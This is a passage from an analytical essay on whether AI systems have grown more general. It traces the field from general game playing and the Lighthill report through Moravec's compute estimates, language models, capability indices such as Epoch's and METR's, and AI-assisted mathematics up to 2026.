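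The General Game Playing competition, which Stanford researchers started in 2005, tested breadth more directly. Each program received the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language shortly before play began, and then had to play without human help. A box of ten specialist programs would fail this test. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 by simulating thousands of games from the current position. In each simulation, it favoured the move $a$ with the highest value of

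$$\bar{x}_a+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{x}_a$ is the average result after that move so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the program has tried it, and $N$ is the number of simulations from that position. The constant $C$ determines how strongly the program favours moves it has rarely tried. Because the simulated games supply the scores, nobody has to write an evaluation function like Deep Blue's.

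General game-playing programs did become broader. Jacques Pitrat's 1968 program covered a much smaller class of board games than the competition did. But the competition still required finite games with complete written rules, which most human work lacks, and in its early years it excluded games with chance or hidden information.

Conversation programs improved much less. In 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner began an annual contest for programs designed to pass as human, and no program ever won its $100,000 prize. A writer for American Heritage who served as a judge could always identify the machines after a couple of questions. When he asked one about declawing cats and pressed it for an answer, it replied that guinea pigs are about as smart as cucumbers.

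Many of the contest's programs used the same method as ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. Winograd explains that ELIZA looked for patterns such as "I am" followed by any words, then put those words into a question beginning "How long have you been". If someone typed "I am therefore I think", it would reply "How long have you been therefore you think". ALICE, which won the annual contest three times between 2000 and 2004, relied on about 40,000 similar patterns. But few serious research groups entered, so the contest results probably understate what was possible.

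IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in February 2011. It searched a stored library for possible answers, scored each one by more than a hundred methods, and combined the scores using weights it had learned from old questions. The clues covered history, science, wordplay and much else, so Watson handled more subjects than any earlier question-answering program. But it only matched short clues to short answers. It also made mistakes that no human contestant would make, such as answering "Toronto" in a category called U.S. Cities. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million trying to adapt Watson to cancer treatment before putting the project on hold in 2016.

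The capability reading is therefore slightly too strong, even for these decades. By 2011 CadiaPlayer could play many unfamiliar games and Watson could answer trivia on almost any subject, and no program of the 1970s did either well. But each gain in breadth stayed within one kind of task. Watson could not play a board game, and CadiaPlayer could not converse about blocks as SHRDLU had. On a list of ten quite different tasks, the best single system of 2011 would probably still have scored little more than a tenth of the total reached by using the best system for each task.

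### New methods with delayed effects

The method reading does worse, because researchers either invented or greatly improved several general ways of learning in this period.

| Method | Development | Early use |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors) | General technique published in 1970, popular for neural networks from 1986 | Pronouncing English text |
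| Convolutional networks (applying the same small detector across a whole image) | 1980, trained by backpropagation from 1989 | Reading handwritten postcodes |
| Recurrent networks (carrying information forward through a sequence) | 1980s, with a much better memory from 1997 | Recognising speech and handwriting |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | Main modern algorithms from 1988–89 | Expert backgammon |
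| Probabilistic inference (weighing uncertain evidence) | Speech models in the 1970s, Bayesian networks in the 1980s | Speech recognition and diagnosis |

Backpropagation illustrates what was new. A network's output depends on numbers called weights, and training changes each weight $w_i$ a little in the direction that reduces the error $L$:

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

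The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the error by starting from the error at the output and working backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. This takes roughly as much computation as a few runs of the network. Changing one weight at a time and running the network again would take a million runs per step for a network with a million weights.

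The same procedure could learn to pronounce words, read digits or steer a van. Each trained network still did only one job, so the best-single-system score hardly changed, but people had to write less for each new job. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes this change in programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s, these programs used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while the best programs a decade later learned everything from examples. Because the later programs got less of their intelligence from programmers, this was progress toward generality before 2010.

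Most researchers did not see it that way at the time. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who spoke at the 2011 symposium, admitted to a reader of his essay *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), "We all had decided that back propagation was a dead end. We were wrong." An observer in 2000 thus had some reason to think the field lacked good ideas about general intelligence, though that judgment now looks mistaken.

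It is reasonable to count these methods as progress from the date of their invention, although nobody could be confident of their value until later. Otherwise, whether the 1980s saw progress would depend on when somebody built a fast enough chip. This judgment risks hindsight bias, since researchers also invented dozens of methods that led nowhere, and it is easy to remember only the successful ones. But a few successes are enough to refute the method reading.

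A defender can reply that the important ideas were older. Researchers had trained simple neural networks in the 1950s, and Arthur Samuel's draughts program of that decade already learned how to score positions. The search rule that CadiaPlayer used is harder to dismiss, because it dates from 2006 and soon led to programs that were better at playing games their programmers had never seen. It meets both requirements for refuting the method reading, since the idea was new and there is evidence that it made programs more general, though only within games. The larger case depends on whether the learning methods produced more general systems after 2012.

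### Missing ideas

In the most influential criticism of the period, the main explanation for slow progress was a lack of ideas. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI, and he spent two months on it. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) concluded that programs worked when programmers had put in a great deal of knowledge about a particular problem, and that a general-purpose program, the field's long-term goal, seemed "as remote as ever".

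Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a program searches further ahead, as in chess. With ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. He therefore thought that more powerful computers would not make general methods work. He also doubted that SHRDLU's methods would extend far beyond its table of blocks, because a large computer had been barely powerful enough for slow conversation about the blocks.

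John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* disputed much of this but agreed that important ideas were missing. McCarthy replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it. He thought Lighthill had overlooked the harder problem of how to represent knowledge of the world in a program at all. He also criticised colleagues who periodically invented a general scheme, such as the General Problem Solver, and expected it to handle any problem once it had the relevant knowledge. Some of them published forecasts on that basis, and the forecasts failed. He still thought that one such scheme would probably work eventually.

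A more recent argument for missing ideas comes from the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells. Biologists have mapped all the connections between them, yet Brooks observes that nobody could simulate how they produce much of the worm's behaviour. A shortage of computing power can hardly be the reason. However, this shows only that people do not understand one animal, and an engineer might build an intelligent machine without that understanding.

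The learning methods are the main evidence on the other side. Brooks says that networks of the 1980s usually had two or three layers, while the "revolutionary" networks of recent years had the same structure but as many as twelve layers (some already had over a hundred). To train them, researchers needed far more computing power, a change to the function each artificial neuron applies to its input, and a way of training the network in stages. The last two are ideas, so the field did lack some, but they are much smaller than the theory of mind that David Deutsch thought it needed.

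### Weak computers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the strongest case that a lack of computing power held AI back. According to Moravec, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second). The few AI laboratories of the 1950s had used some of the largest machines in the world. As budgets tightened and the number of researchers grew, laboratories bought more machines, but cheaper ones. By 1990, a low-end $1,000 personal computer provided 1 MIPS.

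Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye. It appears to carry out about a million detections of edges or movement ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. On that estimate, AI researchers had spent thirty years trying to reproduce human abilities with a hundred-millionth of the necessary power.

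The estimate is very rough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls an earlier calculation from the number of nerve cells that gave 10 million MIPS. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the 1998 paper, counted signals between groups of cells and got 10 billion MIPS. The highest of these figures is a thousand times the lowest, but if computing power doubles every year, that difference changes the date at which machines reach the required level by only about ten years.

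The economist Robin Hanson made a more serious objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available. If it depended on the typical one, the field could speed up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the best one, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had a much faster machine. Hanson added that many AI researchers had avoided the areas Moravec used as examples, such as chess and speech, because they expected those areas to need a lot of computing. They had chosen problems where they thought the programs lacked knowledge, which faster machines might not fix.

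Moravec's reply was fairly convincing about hardware. AI laboratories could not afford supercomputers, and the special parallel computers some received were hard to use. He had tried to run his own robot program on one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while his desktop computer provided 20. Pooling the equipment of a hundred laboratories would have multiplied the power by a hundred, but normal improvement would have done the same in about seven years. He said less about knowledge, but he thought that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and enormous knowledge, which concedes part of Hanson's point.

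Later data on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, seem at first to contradict Moravec's flat line. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected estimates for 123 important learning systems and found that training compute doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010. At that rate, it grew more than 100,000-fold over Moravec's thirty years, about as much as the power of computers in general.

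The two accounts can both be right, because training compute depends on how long a machine runs as well as how fast it is. The trend that Sevilla and colleagues report implies roughly 80 billion operations for a notable system of 1990, which a computer doing a million operations a second would finish in about a day. The same computer would finish the work implied for a 1960 system in less than a second. Researchers could therefore have increased training compute enormously by running the same machines for longer. This calculation is crude, because it treats an arithmetic operation as one instruction and the trend before 2010 rests on only 19 systems. If it is roughly right, the earliest work on learning used far less computing than existing machines could provide, and something other than their speed held it back.

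Training compute had been growing by about half each year, but from 2010 to 2022 it grew more than fourfold each year for most of the systems in the study, doubling about every six months. Chips did not improve that fast, so the extra growth must have come mainly from developers who spent more money, trained for longer or used chips that suited neural networks better.

### Lack of money and effort

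AI winters were periods when funding and interest collapsed. The first began in the early 1970s. According to an overview published with the *Lighthill Report*, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. In the United States, according to Moravec, military support for research fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and the main AI laboratories spent the 1970s on ageing equipment. A second winter followed in the late 1980s, after expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, disappointed many companies. In 1989 the Pentagon dropped a project to build a self-driving truck for the battlefield.

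The Lighthill report was particularly damaging to general AI. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain. He criticised the work between them, which he called "building robots" and which included general problem solving. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected in the same volume that this work was basic research into the mechanisms of intelligent behaviour. A funder who followed Lighthill would have kept supporting the specialists but cut the researchers most likely to build something general.

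But cuts in one country cannot explain a worldwide lack of general systems, and well-funded attempts did not do much better. Starting in 1982, Japan's Fifth Generation project spent several hundred million dollars over ten years on computers designed for logical reasoning, but it did not produce a general reasoner. The project gave researchers both money and machines, so its failure suggests that the method mattered more than either.

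It is also unclear how little effort went into general AI. Voss and Jovanović maintain that only a tiny number of the field's tens of thousands of researchers work directly on AGI. Brooks says, in effect, that general intelligence was always the goal. He estimates that people had put a million person-years into AI research since 1956, and says researchers chose simple worlds like SHRDLU's blocks because they could make progress there on problems that mattered for human-level intelligence. The two sides are partly counting different things, since a researcher can hope for general intelligence but spend a career on a narrow problem such as edge detection.

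Counts of explicit AGI projects support the claim that direct effort was small. Seth Baum's 2017 survey found 45 worldwide. A 2020 update by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum found 72, most of them small or medium-sized, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. By Brooks's count, the journal devoted to AGI published 47 papers in about ten years, while a single computer-vision journal had published 2,080 since 1987. None of these surveys covers the 1970s or 1980s, and they don't show whether the small effort caused any lack of progress or resulted from it. Researchers may have neglected general AI because funders did not support it, or because the people who tried it kept failing.

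### Perception and common sense

Another explanation, which Minsky gave, is that things people find easy are hard for computers. In a 1988 book, Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or do an intelligence test like an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does them well and without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people find it hard even though it may be simple.

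Moravec later described the idea as a landscape slowly being flooded by rising water. Arithmetic and memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountaintops. He put a person's capacity for ordinary calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, so even a 1950s machine could beat people at arithmetic, but he estimated that matching the retina alone would take 1,000 MIPS.

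This explains much of the history better than a lack of ideas or money does. Programs proved theorems and played respectable chess decades before they could recognise everyday objects. Lighthill reported in 1973 that laboratories around the world were disenchanted with machines that combined a camera and an arm, whose coordination was no better than what an octopus can learn. Common sense fits this explanation less well, because it depends partly on knowing facts as well as on unconscious processing. Cyc's staff could write down those facts one by one, but nobody knows how to write down what a robot needs in order to walk.

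Moravec's paradox is largely compatible with the explanation that computers were too weak. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec said that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in trying to get full intelligence from the conscious surface of human thought. If most thinking is unconscious and takes a great deal of computing, then perception seemed impossible partly because the machines were too slow.

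### The acceleration after 2010

An explanation is more convincing if it also predicts that progress would speed up around 2012. Moravec's paradox alone doesn't predict this, since perception was just as hard in 2012 as in 1972. If the obstacle was missing ideas, progress should have sped up only after someone found the right one, but the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition was mostly an old design. Its few new tricks helped, but someone could probably have thought of them during the previous thirty years if everything else had been in place.

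Money explains the later progress better than it explains how that progress began. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, very large training runs start with AlphaGo in late 2015, three years after the result on images. Companies seem to have invested heavily because the methods had started to work. Their spending then sped up progress beyond what better chips alone would have allowed, so a lack of money could have prolonged the slow period even if it did not cause it.

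Limited computing power is the best-supported of the explanations, and Moravec used it to predict progress in advance. He wrote in 1998 that the power available to AI programs had doubled every year since 1990, had reached 500 MIPS, and would bring much more progress. The 2012 network ran on two graphics cards that together could perform up to about three trillion operations a second, or roughly 3 million MIPS. Doubling every year from 500 MIPS in 1998 would have given about 8 million MIPS by 2012, which is close for a forecast of this kind.

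His argument also has a problem with timing. If AI programs had 500 times more computing power in 1998 than in 1990, general systems should have started to improve in the 1990s, but they hardly did. A more plausible version is that learning methods need a lot of computing power before they beat programs that people write by hand. Moravec himself wrote that at 1 MIPS the best results come from finely handcrafted programs, while programs that use 100 MIPS have so many parameters that a learning procedure adjusts them better than a programmer can. If so, faster computers had little effect on general AI until they made the learning methods of the 1980s worth using on large problems.

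Even that leaves out data. Hinton's team trained its network on more than a million labelled photographs, most of them from the Web, and no such collection existed in 1990. Hanson was therefore partly right that some of the field lacked knowledge rather than computing power. Cyc's staff had been trying to supply that knowledge by hand since 1984, but Web users produced far more of it by writing to one another.

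## Have single systems become more general since about 2012?

Single systems have become much more general since 2012, though most of the change came after 2018, when developers began training large networks on text from the Web. Before then, researchers had methods that could learn many tasks, but each system they trained could usually do only one.

### One method, many specialists

DeepMind's Atari agent shows the difference between a general method and a general system. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, tested it on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977. The agent received the picture on the screen and the score, and nobody told it the rules. It used a convolutional network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward it could expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Training shifted each estimate toward

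$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward from the move, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If a move leads to a situation from which the agent expects to score, the estimate for that move rises, then the estimate for the move before it, and so on backwards.

On 29 of the games, the agent reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score, counting random play as zero. On Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything, it did no better than random play.

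The designers used the same network layout and settings for every game, with the benefit that no programmer had to study the games. But they trained a new network from scratch for each one, so a network that had learned Breakout could not play Space Invaders. DeepMind had built 49 specialized systems, and the best of them would have scored little more than a forty-ninth of their combined total on the full set of games.

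*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which extended this to harder games. Its network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these outputs to look ahead and usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The network is then trained to imitate the search results, so the next search starts from better estimates. After nine hours of training on thousands of specialized chips, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

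Deep Blue's designers supplied about 8,000 chess features, while AlphaZero's supplied little more than the rules. Both DeepMind systems are good evidence against the method reading, since the same procedure produced strong players of very different games. They are weak evidence against the capability reading, because each network was trained for only one game.

### One system, many tasks

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first language model with a noticeable ability to do many tasks without retraining. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict the next word on about eight million web pages, then tested it on tasks for which it had no special training. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (Internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after an article and let the model continue. The summaries were barely better than three sentences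 picked at random from the article, so GPT-2 could attempt many tasks, but with limited skill.

GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested it by giving it a few worked examples of a task followed by a new case, without changing any weights. It added two-digit numbers correctly every time, three-digit numbers about 80% of the time and five-digit numbers about 9% of the time. It also translated, answered trivia questions and unscrambled words.

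*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a broader test the same year, with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Guessing gives a score of 25%. GPT-3 scored 44%, and in 2023 OpenAI reported a score of 86% for GPT-4. A specialist program that answered every question in its one subject correctly and guessed the rest would have scored about 26%.

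DeepMind's Gato applied the same idea outside language. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Zolna and colleagues (2022) converted text, images, button presses and robot joint movements into sequences of numbers, and trained one network to predict the next number. With the same weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks.

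Gato was less general than that number suggests. Much of its training data came from specialist agents, which it learned to imitate, so it was partly a collection of specialists' skills combined in one network. When the researchers gave it demonstrations of four tasks they had left out of its training, the earlier training helped with some of them but not with an Atari boxing game.

The capability reading was therefore false by 2020 at the latest. GPT-3 was mediocre at most things, but it did a far wider range of them than any earlier program, without being rebuilt for each one. Later models also take images and sound as input and can operate a computer. Their abilities remain uneven. In *AI #196*, his newsletter of late November, Mowshowitz (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini Neon among the newest models and still calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing.

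### Why predicting text teaches many abilities

It is not obvious that a program trained to guess the next word should learn arithmetic. The training procedure itself is simple. A program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads the tokens so far and gives every possible next token a probability. Its error over a text of $T$ tokens is

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

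where $x_t$ is the token that really came next. The error is small if the network gave the real tokens high probabilities. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to reduce it, and the process repeats for trillions of tokens. Most language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It lets the network draw on any earlier token directly, and chips can process all the tokens of a training text at once.

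At first, the network can reduce its error by learning which words are common and which tend to follow one another. After that, more and more of its remaining errors are in places where a good guess requires knowledge. In Winograd's fish example, the next word after "the fish was bought by the cook" might well be "who", but after "the fish was bought by the river", "where" is more likely. A network that gets both right must somehow distinguish people from places. In other passages, a good guess depends on the fact that Lima is in Peru, that 17 plus 25 is 42, or that a character who has left the room can't hear the conversation.

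The Web contains examples of nearly every task that people do in writing, and one set of weights has to predict all of them. The network therefore benefits from learning skills it can reuse across several kinds of text, such as keeping track of who did what. The preceding text also indicates which task to do. A page of English sentences with French translations is likely to continue with another translation, which is why GPT-3 could work from examples in its input. The Atari agent had no such input and needed a new network for each game.

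This explains why prediction rewards many abilities, but not how the network achieves them. If a phrase comes up again, memorising it reduces the error as well as understanding the subject does.

Developers often report the error as perplexity, $e^L$. A perplexity of 10 means that the network's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published the improvement in its models' perplexity over time and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity has the advantage of covering every subject in the text at once, but it depends on the choice of text and on how the program splits it, and a given fall in perplexity doesn't correspond to a fixed change in what the model can do.

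### Instructions, rewards and tools

A model that only predicts text is awkward to use. If someone asks it a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the Web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that people had written to a set of requests. People then ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and the researchers trained a second network to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the model to produce answers that the second network scored highly. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The smaller model presumably knew less, so instruction training mainly helps people use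 abilities that a model already has.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improves models further. The model writes out its working, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) tried this in *DeepSeek-R1* on a model that had received no instruction training. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. The model also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer, so it may make a model's abilities more uneven while improving them.

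Tools fill other gaps. GPT-3 could rarely add five-digit numbers, but a model that can write and run code can add them with a one-line program. Whether this makes the model itself more capable depends on how one defines capability. Burnell and colleagues compare saying that it does to concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may be hard to separate. Unlike the box of specialists, a language model with tools can choose a tool for a task nobody foresaw, or write a new one.

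### Winograd schemas and Turing tests

Researchers have designed several tests specifically to detect general ability. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed one that came out of Winograd's work on language. In the best-known example, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the machine must say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase but leaves the grammar the same, so a program apparently needs common sense about trophies and suitcases. Minsky had said the field was neglecting this kind of common sense.

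At a competition in 2016, programs had to get 90% right to win $25,000. The best got 58%. In 2019, GPT-2 got about 71% on the standard set of problems without specific training on such problems. By the end of that year, a language model with extra training on similar sentences had passed 90%, close to human performance.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023), who include two of the test's inventors, accept in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that systems had beaten the test but argue that common sense remained unsolved. There was already some evidence for their view. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) wrote about 44,000 new problems and removed those that a program could solve from simple associations between words. The best system then scored 79%, against 94% for people. Some of the earlier success had evidently come from those associations, but 79% is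 still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person, had also seemed out of reach when judges at the Loebner contest could spot the programs within a couple of questions. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a controlled version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy young person who knew Internet culture, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual person. They picked it only 36% of the time without that persona.

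ELIZA, the 1960s program that turned people's statements into questions, passed 23% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona passed 21% of the time. GPT-4o could write programs and answer questions on law, while ELIZA could only rearrange sentences. The test rated them about equally, so it measures how a machine comes across in conversation, which depends partly on what judges expect a machine to sound like. GPT-4.5's result shows that machines can now keep up ordinary conversation for five minutes, but it is weak evidence about anything else.

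### Scoring a whole range of abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the full range more directly in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide this into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

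| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained in seven of the ten abilities, so the advance was fairly general and not limited to mathematics. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories because they could not retain what they learned from one conversation to the next. That is a serious weakness in a worker, who is expected to learn more about the job over time.

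The totals are less precise than they look. Equal weighting is convenient but has little theoretical basis, and a system that could not store any new long-term memories could still score 90%. The rise from 27% to 57% in about two and a half years therefore does not mean that the remaining 43 points will take another three and a half years.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also criticise earlier tests of this kind, including this one, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Their framework, from March 2026, compares systems with a sample of adults on ten faculties. These include attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and executive functions such as planning, as well as problem solving and social cognition, which each require several of the other faculties. The framework scores each faculty separately,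 so a system with strong mathematics and a weak memory would still get a low score for memory. A system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work.

The framework is so far mainly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with profiles of three hypothetical systems, and say that good tests are largely missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Many existing tests are also public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Researchers cannot yet use the framework to tell whether machines have become more general.

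### The Epoch index and METR's time horizons

The broadest index with regular updates is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It deals with a basic problem, which is that a test only distinguishes models for a few years before they all get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the solution in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ is

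$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ describes how sharply scores rise with capability. This is essentially the chess rating formula with benchmarks as the opponents. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose model A gets 50% on an easy test and 5% on a hard one, while model B gets 95% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. With $\alpha_b=1$, B is about 2.9 units above A. If model C then gets 95% on the hard test, it is another 2.9 units above B, although it would get 99.7% on the easy test, almost a perfect score. In this way, overlapping tests can form one long scale.

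On Epoch's scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on that model. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch chose the scale, so the scores have no absolute meaning, and none of them represents human ability. The index also combines the benchmark results into one number. Many of the benchmarks test mathematics, programming and academic knowledge, so rapid gains in those areas could raise the index even if other abilities did not improve.

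The research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) uses a unit that is easier to interpret. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, while METR records how long they take. Models then try the same tasks. METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, which one can write as

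$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off with length. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time, and $h$ is its 50% time horizon. Reliable performance extends much less far. If $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and for the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the paper gives 15 minutes and 59 minutes.

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon is about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and just over three and a half hours for GPT-5. That is a sixtyfold rise in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, reached at least 16 hours.

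METR states several limits to its measure. It calls values above 16 hours unreliable because its set contains too few tasks of that length, and in March 2026 it made a correction to its method that lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. A horizon of 12 hours also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a day and a half. The tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, while much office work depends on knowing the colleagues and the history of a project. Nearly all the tasks involve computers, so the measure covers one broad occupation. Within that occupation, though, the horizon does track something close to generality, because a task that takes a person all day usually requires planning, reading, debugging and many other skills.

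### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

In mathematics, a hard test stopped being useful within fourteen months. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems from professional mathematicians, each with a definite answer that a program can check. The best model at the time solved about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch declared the test saturated. The ARC-AGI puzzles, whose meaning researchers dispute, are also mostly saturated.

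The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch replaced the original set in June 2026 with a corrected one of 43 problems, after finding errors that affected 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. Some early failures may have been correct answers to faulty questions. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to many of its problems. Neither the errors nor OpenAI's involvement comes close to explaining a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

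A model can still do well on such tests without being able to produce new mathematics, so results on unsolved problems are more informative. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts claiming to solve open problems or make progress on them. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* (2026) notes that confirming these claims could take some time. Some manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. McBurnett reports in *After the heroes* (2026) that he downloaded all of the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, but did not understand any of them. Consistency alone doesn't establish that a proof proves the theorem stated in its title.

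Mathematicians have checked the Riemann hypothesis much more thoroughly. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts as the sum $1+1/2^s+1/3^s+\dots$ and can be extended to nearly all complex numbers $s$. The hypothesis is that wherever the function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, the real part of $s$ is exactly ½. If this is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

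On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained that week that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that the statement correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis.

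The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, therefore checked both. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they took the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already written in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof, and the community said it was fully confident that the proof is correct.

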